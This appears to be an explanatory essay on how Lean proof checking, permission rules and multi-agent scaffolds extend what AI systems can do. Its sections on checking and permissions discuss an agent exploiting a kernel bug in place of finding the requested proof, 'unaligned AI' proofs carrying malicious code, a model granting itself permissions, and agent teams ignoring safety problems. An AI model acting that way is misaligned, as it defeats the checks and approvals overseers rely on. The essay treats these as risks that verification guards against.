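Each of the three possible barriers applies to a different kind of calculation. A model that has to answer at once is limited in principle on long chains of dependent steps, but writing out the steps removes that limit. Training is the obstacle to multiplying in a single pass, though small models have been trained to do it for numbers of up to nine digits. Developers could probably train models to multiply longer numbers this way, but they have little reason to, because a processor can do it at almost no cost.

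Speed matters even more for larger calculations. Suppose an engineer needs a simulation with a trillion steps. At one token per step and 100 tokens per second, a model would need more than 300 years to write it out. A processor that completes a billion steps per second finishes in under 17 minutes. A better model would not change this much, since the delay comes from running billions of weights to carry out a single instruction. Fast, exact execution also makes proof checkers and test suites useful for checking a model's work.

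## Checking proofs and code with a separate program

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Language models now prove major theorems, and training has made them much better at finding their own mistakes. Even so, demand for outside checks has grown, and mathematicians still put the most important of these proofs through a checker, usually Lean.

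### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Lean is now the most popular proof-checking program among mathematicians. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

A fully detailed proof has too many steps to write by hand, so users call tactics, small programs that fill in steps for them. The tactics must produce a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's core language. Suppose one part of the record proves that if *n* is even then *n*² is even, and another part proves that 6 is even. Where the record combines them, Lean's kernel checks that the second part supplies what the first requires, then accepts that 6² is even. It checks the whole record this way, down to the definitions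 and axioms, and rejects the proof if it finds any mismatch.

The kernel only checks proof terms. According to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics therefore don't threaten the system's soundness. *Type Checking in Lean 4* extends this to any program that produces proofs. Nobody has to trust the program, however complex it is, because the kernel checks its proofs. This includes language models, whose proofs the kernel checks the same way it checks a person's.

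Errors in the kernel itself do matter, which is the main reason to keep it small. A small kernel is also easier for outsiders to rewrite independently. *What is the kernel?* describes this as feasible for "citizen scientists." In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers in a public collection.

### A bug in the trusted core

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain unusual definitions. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because that version had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report.

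Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, criticized Lean for putting so much into its kernel. Paulson also doubted the value of independent checkers, knowing of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. The mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from false proofs in circulation, but the result suggests that fooling two up-to-date checkers is much harder than fooling one.

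Breitner says stronger models have raised a new worry that an agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding the requested proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being told to, but wanted a checker that could rule it out. Claude wrote that checker, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent.

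### From the Olympiad to research mathematics

Google DeepMind built its proof-writing system AlphaProof on Lean, as Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) mentions. For the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, people translated the problems into Lean's language, and AlphaProof searched for proofs that Lean would accept. It solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Their combined score was at silver-medal level.

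A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The models had learned to avoid or catch enough of their own errors to work without Lean, but human graders still decided whether the proofs were right.

In 2026 Lean became a common way to check AI-written results, because models had learned to write Lean code in huge quantities. Hales recalls that a computer-checkable proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a team of its agents had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

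The next month OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, more than half of them without Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. Three known failures among roughly 400 papers is a good record for models working without a checker, although readers may not have examined all of them closely. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), by Avigad, Buzzard and other leading experts on computer-checked proof, also describes AI as remarkably good at proving theorems with and without formal code.

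### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero and has deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof developed with Claude, consisting of 17.4 million lines of Lean. He did not publish a version in ordinary language because it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

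Mathematicians could not read such a proof in any reasonable time, and they had reason to be wary of its source because Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before. According to Huxiu, Alpöge admitted that the timing was bad but denied a commercial motive.

The proof's standing did not depend on settling that question. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, on four grounds:

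- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof appeared.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version.
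- The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel, con-leche and several checkers by other programmers all accepted the exported file.

The checkers worked from the exported file because it contains only the proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with them. Lean's manual recommends this procedure for high-risk cases, including proofs by "unaligned AI."

Lean's official kernel, which Claude did not write, accepted both the Riemann proof and the proof that con-leche is reliable, so the check is not circular even though Claude had a role in writing con-leche. Someone who distrusts everything Claude has produced can leave out con-leche and still have several other verdicts.

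*AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. A cut that large could remove something essential, but the same tools can check the short version against the same statement, so nobody has to take Claude's word that the proof is still valid.

The shorter version should also make the proof easier to study. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 035* that the checks establish the result without explaining it. Torres also contrasts the Lean proof with a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, which another mathematician posted on the day Alpöge released the Lean code. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft. Models can evidently find faults in a long written argument quickly. But if they had found none, the draft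 could still have contained errors they were unable to notice.

### Errors in the published record

Lean checks human work just as strictly. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, and few people could have read it all. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a Lean version of the proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says its staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

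Most of the problems the agents found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. But at 34 points the agents had to depart notably from the published record. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification relies. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

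A human reader can pass over a gap because the conclusion seems plausible or the author is an authority. In Lean, the agents could not continue until they filled the gap or found a way around it. The classification was correct, as its experts had believed, but part of the published justification did not hold.

### What training can absorb

An author checks a proof to find mistakes. Models can learn to do this through training, and the Olympiad results and OpenAI's papers suggest that they largely have.

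Readers want a separate check because the model's own assurance is a poor reason to believe a result. A model that misunderstood a step may misunderstand it again on rereading. Readers who suspect the model or its developer of misleading them have as much reason to doubt the assurance as the result. More training makes the model right more often, but it doesn't tell readers which proofs are still wrong.

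A good track record could partly replace a separate check. People believe experts who have rarely been wrong, and they could reasonably believe a model for the same reason, especially on routine results. But someone other than the model has to check its earlier proofs to establish that record. The record is also weaker evidence for a proof that is much longer and stranger than the earlier ones.

Building the checker into the model would not solve this problem. Engineers could perhaps compile Lean's kernel into a model's weights, as Percepta did with a program interpreter. But a reader could rely on the verdict only after confirming that the weights contained a correct kernel and that the model had used it, which is much more complicated than running Lean separately.

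Mathematicians wanted outside checks on proofs before AI began writing them. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Peter Scholze asked Lean's users in 2021 to validate a complicated new proof. AI models now do most of the translation into Lean that once made checking so laborious, while Lean's kernel still checks the proof. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI to verify research papers in Lean and gives instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model.

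### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A checker certifies the statement as someone wrote it in Lean, which may not be the statement they had in mind. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. A careless version in Lean applies this to all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this version as a well-formed statement but reject any attempted proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

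A mismatch can also arise without any error in the code. Around 38 of the 290 Lean packages in OpenAI's release do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code verified the proof of the conjecture.

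For the Riemann hypothesis, people had settled the formal statement in advance. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote. When the Xena post appeared, Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He considered the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement was right. That is reasonable, since most mistakes in such a list would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But this evidence is less direct than having experts read the definitions.

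Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, raise the further objection that a model translating a written proof into Lean may quietly replace a faulty argument with one that works. Lean's check then supports the theorem but not the written proof. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't prevent experts from settling what a particular theorem means. If the Lean statement correctly expresses the theorem, Lean's check establishes the theorem even if the written proof is faulty.

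### Proofs about software

The same method works for programs. A test suite runs a program on selected inputs, while a proof can cover every input of a given kind. Such proofs were rare because they took so long to write. Huxiu mentions one exception, Amazon's access-rule language Cedar, which programmers have verified with the help of Lean.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs it found first. One set of proofs, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

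Anyone can rerun the proof without trusting Claude, but the exact statement it proves matters as much here as in mathematics. The proof shows that con-leche never accepts a false theorem, but not that it accepts every valid proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that anyone who applies a proof about a Lean program to the compiled version also has to trust the compiler. This applies to con-leche too, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. An error in one compiler is unlikely to occur in the other as well.

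### Permissions

Permissions also have to come from outside the model. McAteer notes that when Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, it replaced human approval of every change with permission rules. Such rules might let an agent edit a project's files but require the owner's approval to delete a database. Training can teach the model when to ask, how to explain the request, and perhaps even how to predict the answer. But correctly predicting that the owner would agree does not give the model permission, just as an employee cannot authorize a payment by guessing that the boss would approve it. Unlike a proof, which is valid whether or not anyone checks it, a permission exists only if someone entitled to give it has done so. If the model could grant its own permissions, only its own judgment would limit its actions, and the owner set the rule to avoid relying on that judgment.

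## Coordinating many agents

Dozens of agents, all running on one Anthropic model, wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Coordinating them meant choosing which theorem each agent would prove, passing on the results and keeping the agents from repeating one another's work. In most systems this is the job of an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task among other agents, called subagents, and combines what they return. Training can teach a model much of this job. On many tasks, however, a single agent does at least as well as a team with the same budget.

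### How an orchestrator works

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately minimal team of agents for rebuilding software. The team gets a manual and a program it can run but not inspect, and has to write a program that behaves the same way.

The lead agent has an extra tool that starts a worker on a subtask, such as finding out how the program handles missing files. When the lead calls this tool, the scaffold opens a new context window, puts in the worker's role and the subtask, and calls the model. The worker doesn't receive the full request or see the other workers' conversations. It runs commands in a sandbox that the whole team shares. When it produces a final report, the scaffold adds the report to the lead's context. The lead can then reopen the same worker, with its history intact, to ask a follow-up question,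 start a different worker, or begin writing the program itself.

Anthropic's Claude Research, which searches the web and a user's documents, follows the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, a lead agent analyzes the question, plans a strategy and launches several subagents that search in parallel.

### Time, context and separate attempts

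Extra agents can save time by working in parallel. Suppose a team can divide a fraction *p* of a task evenly among *n* agents, while the rest has to happen in sequence. By Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computer engineering, the team finishes at most

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast as one agent. If the team can divide 80% of the task, ten agents make it at most 1/(0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster. A hundred agents raise this to 4.8, and no number of agents can get past 5, because the remaining fifth takes as long as before.

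The formula assumes that the team's total work is no more than one agent would do, which is rarely true. Samway and colleagues' teams took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long as a solo agent. Running many agents at once doesn't guarantee a faster result either. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, found that Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at a time than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but saved no more time.

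Each extra agent also adds a context window. A subagent can read fifty web pages and return one paragraph, so the pages never enter the orchestrator's window. Garg (2026) considers this more valuable than speed in long projects, though the essay, *The Orchestrator's Tax*, draws on a single incident. The orchestrator still has to read the subagents' reports, and a window of *W* tokens holds at most *W*/*m* messages of *m* tokens each (*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, 2026). With a 200,000-token window and 2,000-token reports, the limit is 100 subagents at a time. A bigger team needs layers of orchestrators, or a shared record from which each agent reads only what it needs.

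Several copies of a model can also attempt the same problem without communicating, and software then takes a vote on their answers. In the million-step Tower of Hanoi run, software compared the copies' answers.

### One agent with a team's budget

In 2025 Anthropic reported results for a team of research agents. According to ZenML's summary, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 working together outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many as a chat. The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, and the test doesn't show how one agent would have performed with the same number.

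In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team of agents had beaten a single attempt by one model. When the single model could make several attempts and vote on the answer, the team's advantage disappeared in 53 of these comparisons. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than single agents given several attempts or a matched budget.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, had five agents answer a question and then debate it. The debate was more accurate than a single attempt but less accurate than a vote on the answers the agents gave before debating. Across 14 pairings of models and tests, the single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5% and the vote 74.7%.

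Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of how this can happen. In each round of discussion, let a wrong agent switch to the right answer with probability *a* and a right agent switch to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a fraction *p* of the agents are right, the expected change in one round is

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

which is negative whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the discussion pulls every group toward 75%. A group that starts at 60% improves, and one that starts at 90% gets worse. Real agents respond to how many of their peers agree, which the model ignores, but it does explain why debate could help weak models and hurt strong ones.

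Debate is also expensive because each agent has to read the others' answers. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, it costs as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate attempts, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. Five agents debating for two rounds, with answers as long as the question, use as many tokens as 20 separate attempts.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team, giving each system the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two tests, compared with 38.0% for a debating pair and 37.6% for agents working in sequence. Teams did clearly better only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At larger budgets, the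 single agent was best or statistically tied for best. However, Gemini models tended to stop reasoning well before a single call's budget ran out, so teams that made several calls could get more reasoning from the same nominal budget.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this result. If *C* is everything a single agent can read, *M* is a set of messages that other agents wrote from *C*, and *Y* is the right answer, then

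I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes. The inequality guarantees an advantage only to an agent that makes perfect use of its context, and real models overlook things in long or cluttered text. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up in those conditions.

The argument also assumes that the single agent already has all the evidence. Subagents that search different websites or test different parts of a program bring in new evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that communication can add information only if the agents hold different evidence, but different evidence does not guarantee a good answer. In one of the paper's experiments, each agent received part of the evidence for a four-way choice, and the debating agents still did worse than random guessing.

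### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each of six benchmarks covering many kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: agents that never communicated, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, and a mix of the last two. There were 260 configurations, 180 of them on the four benchmarks with full cost records. The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change for the worst and best kinds of team.

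| Benchmark | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

The work records help explain the extremes. One financial question, about a merger, divided naturally into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which three agents could investigate at once. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. The multi-agent team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs only used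 up the budget.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table supports this only loosely. Some teams improved on office tasks, where single agents were strong, and teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where they were weak. How well the task divides seems to matter more. Their full formula, which includes the number of tools and several measures of coordination, explains a little over a third of the variation in held-out results. It is better at ranking arrangements, and picks the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice.

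The comparison held tools, prompts and the maximum number of iterations equal, but it did not hold tokens equal in the way Tran and Kiela did. The researchers estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, so part of the gain in finance may come from extra computation. The models tested, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind those of late 2026.

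Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reached a similar view from practice in 2025. It recommended teams of agents for valuable tasks that involve heavy parallel work or more information than one context window can hold. It advised against them for tasks, including most coding, in which agents must share the same context or depend closely on one another.

### Where more agents help with software

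Samway and colleagues' results suggest that this advice no longer fully holds for coding. On 200 rebuilding tasks, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents outscored a solo Sol agent, at three to seven times the cost. The researchers did not match budgets, so a solo agent might have closed some of the gap with more attempts. However, they measured which uses of the extra money improved results.

Workers were most useful for planning. When they only explored the original program and the lead wrote and tested the new one alone, the team scored as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. A Sol lead with planners running on Luna, a much cheaper model, achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of the added cost. When the Luna workers wrote code instead, the team did worse than Sol working alone.

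This fits the theory about information. The team could discover the hidden program's behavior only by running it, and each additional planner tested something new. The score kept rising as the number of planners grew from two to sixteen, while extra programmers and testers stopped helping after four. A different benchmark supplied the file layout and unit tests in advance, so the team had less to discover, and it gained most from delegating the programming.

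Letting the agents message one another while they worked did not improve scores, and teams using the weakest model scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower. Workers mostly sent status reports to a lead agent that would receive their results anyway.

Cheap subagents may be useful more widely. *Delegent* (2026) uses a leading model for the main loop and a small model on local hardware for all the subagents. In eight of nine coding and search evaluations, this cut spending on the leading model by more than half while performance held up, though waiting for the local model added some delay.

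### Learning when to delegate

Models differ in how readily they start subagents. On accounting tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started them in 89% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12% to 13%. Fable scored slightly lower with the scaffold that allowed subagents, so it appears to delegate out of habit rather than because delegation improves its results.

Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observed the opposite habit in *Singularity-Bench*. They gave agents 12 hours and four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models) to build software that serves a large language model to many users, and scored the software by simulated income per GPU-hour. When they allowed subagents, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol started any, and GPT-6.1 Sol repeatedly reminded itself to use none unless asked. When they then required at least five subagent tasks, Opus's score rose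 from $7.31 to $10.32, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09.

The two models divided the work differently. Opus started six subagents and gave those working on speed a GPU of their own, so they could test their ideas. GPT-6.1 Sol started 18 and gave them small pieces of the existing design to improve, but it reserved all GPU work for itself, so every experiment had to wait for the lead agent. The lead agent spent 28% of its tool calls on coordination and completed 8 full tests instead of 21. GPT-6.1 Sol had replaced the starting design within an hour when it worked alone, but with subagents it kept that design and patched it.

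Each condition had only one run, and teamwork may explain little of Opus's gain. Its solo run had stopped after about seven of the 12 hours. In another solo run, with a lower reasoning setting, Opus earned $11.07 and cost less to run than the team. GPT-6.1 Sol's loss is easier to interpret because the records show how the division of work led to the weaker design.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning to teach Kimi K2.5 to coordinate subagents. Among the systems surveyed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), it was the only industrial one whose developer had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator this way. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that training changed only the orchestrator's weights, while the subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model. If the subagents had been trained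 at the same time, training would have rewarded or penalized them for the final answer, regardless of how well each had done its own work.

The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (starting subagents) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result).

Without the first part, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself and never learned whether delegation would help. But it could earn that bonus by starting subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards completed subtasks. Training gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, after which the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

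Moonshot also limited the number of critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when subagents run at the same time. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps).

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which take 5, 5 and 50 steps. The stage counts as 51 steps, because only the longest job is added to the orchestrator's step. If the same work were divided evenly, at 20 steps each, the stage would count as 21. The limit therefore favors dividing work evenly, and using more subagents doesn't help unless it shortens the longest job.

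The prompts didn't include instructions to use subagents, but many tasks were too large for one agent to finish within its step limit. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* page, the finished system can direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 coordinated steps, without developers defining roles in advance.

On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% as a swarm. But a single agent that discarded its old history when the context filled up scored 74.9%. Better context management therefore gave one agent most of the improvement, which supports Garg's view of what subagents are for. The swarm's speed is harder to get another way. On a broad information-gathering test, the swarm reached the same quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. If both did the same total work, Amdahl's law implies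 that at least 78% of it ran in parallel when the swarm was 4.5 times as fast.

The report compares the swarm with single agents, so it doesn't show how well K2.5 would have directed subagents without this training. But the orchestrator learned from rewards to delegate, without a set workflow.

### A team inside one model

A model can also absorb coordination by taking over the subagents' roles itself. *Chain-of-Agents* (2025) converted records of multi-agent systems at work into single continuous records in which one model acts as planner, tool user and checker in turn. The researchers fine-tuned models on these records, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software could check. The resulting models switch roles by themselves, so the scaffold no longer has to pass work between agents.

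Some models develop similar behavior without any records of teams. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contained many more questions and answers, changes of viewpoint and conflicts between positions than the output of ordinary chat models. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, and this conversational style became more common.

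These findings may help explain why debating teams do so poorly against one agent with the same budget. Agents that have all read the same question can offer one another objections and alternatives, but a reasoning model already produces many of those itself. However, one model writes this internal debate token by token, so it saves no time and fills a single context window. An early mistake also stays in the context for the rest of the debate, whereas separate attempts start without it.

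### What the Fermat team needed

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed many copies of the model running at once because of its size. According to Anthropic, the agents wrote about six billion tokens in 11 days. At 100 tokens per second, one copy would have taken almost two years.

The first attempts failed. The agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work from these attempts makes up only about 7% of the final proof, not counting routine code.

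The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform for joint work on Lean proofs. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Suppose theorem A follows from theorems B and C. Once all three statements are in the tree, one agent can prove B, another can prove C, and a third can prove A assuming B and C. Each agent needs to read only the statements of the other theorems, not their proofs. The agents used the tree to choose what to prove next, so none had to remember the whole project. They could also search plain-language descriptions of the theorems, which helped them reuse results.

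Few projects are this easy to divide among agents. Mathematicians had already worked out the proof, and the agents followed a published, simplified version of it. Every piece had a precise statement, and Lean could check each one separately.

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia, helped design the platform and chose the project. During the run, Peng's only mathematical guidance was to occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents chose definitions, found intermediate steps and proved about 30,300 theorems. The final proof uses 29,500 of them. The scaffold provided the project's shared memory and the checking.

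Smaller teams can also use Prove2Me. In another experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions worked together entirely through the platform. In three days they produced a Lean proof of Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

For ordinary software, a shared set of files can do part of the same job. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on one codebase without active human intervention. For about $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system.

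### When each agent leaves the checking to another

The Fermat agents could rely on Lean to reject a bad proof. In most projects, someone on the team has to notice a problem and act on it, and teams of agents can be worse at this than a single agent. The newsletter theslowai compares an earlier Anthropic finding of this kind to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person in a group assumes that someone else will report the problem.

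*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) found that, on software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than agents working alone and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. This accounted for much of the difference in safety between teams and single agents. Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticize one another's work did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the whole team did.

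So more communication was not enough, as it had not been for Samway and colleagues' programmers. The two successful remedies likely worked because they settled who had to check or what everyone had to check for. Both are instructions, so a developer could put them in the scaffold today or train an orchestrator to issue them.

How the team is organized also matters. Kim and colleagues estimate from records of the agents' work that coordination failures multiplied errors by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when an orchestrator reviewed the results. These estimates probably overstate the practical effect, because teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

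### Copies, files and messages

Whether to delegate, how to divide a task, which model to use for each part and who checks the result are all policy decisions. Kimi K2.5 shows that a model can learn to make at least the first two from rewards, and instructions still correct many of the mistakes models make with the others. In Samway and colleagues' experiments, a lead agent that could keep working while its workers ran often ended the task before they had finished. Telling it to collect every report before ending the task removed the resulting loss of about six points.

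The resource is the set of running copies, the files they share, and the software that carries messages between them. The copies can all use the same weights, but each needs its own context and processor time. No copy can read another's context, so anything they share has to pass through a file or a message. Training one model to play every role removes the need for some copies, especially those that would only have debated the same evidence. But a single sequence of tokens still can't do the work of many at once, so the largest and most divisible projects will still need multiple copies.

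## The skeptics' argument from missing functions, and the replies

Some skeptics accept that current AI is impressive but doubt that it can become dangerous, because it lacks something that every capable person has. Their argument has three premises:

1. An AI agent general enough to be dangerous must have a certain function, such as learning on the job.
2. Current models lack that function in their weights.
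3. The current approach, which trains large language models and builds software around them, cannot supply what the weights lack.

If all three are true, the current approach will not produce a dangerous general agent. But the last premise is false for several functions. A model may be unable to multiply two 20-digit numbers in one pass, but an agent can get the exact answer from a processor. Lean can check the model's proofs, and a scaffold can run as many copies of the model as the budget allows. An agent's danger depends on what the whole system can do, whichever component does it.

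The skeptics' argument is stronger where the substitute outside the model works badly, and learning from experience is the best example. Notes helped the banking agents mainly on tasks they had already seen, and Xu and colleagues argue that such notes cannot replace real memory.

### Patel's case about learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, made the best-known version of the argument in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent probably more than a hundred hours building small tools for the show, using models to rewrite transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models' work five out of ten, but the bigger problem was that they never got better at it. His human editors had improved by noticing small things about what the audience liked, without anyone designing a training program for each part of their job.

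Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by passing notes from one student to the next. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to a new student, who has to play from them without any practice. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Models picked up Patel's style partway through a session, after he had rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but they lost it when the session ended. Information was also lost within a session when compaction replaced the earlier conversation with a summary. Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimization it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

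Several months later, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on the podcast, according to Transformer.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also points to the many practice environments that companies pay for to teach models tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might someday need, so Patel reasons that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close if they won't.

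He also describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said that developers could easily train a model for that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a separate training run for every small chore would cost more than it saved.

The macrophage example is more convincing than the dilemma about practice environments. A company that expected to have a model that could truly learn in three years would still have good reason to sell spreadsheet skills until then. Patel himself accepts that it makes sense to train common skills once and share them among all copies of a model. But no developer could prepare a model in advance for the habits of every laboratory.

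### What a dangerous agent would need

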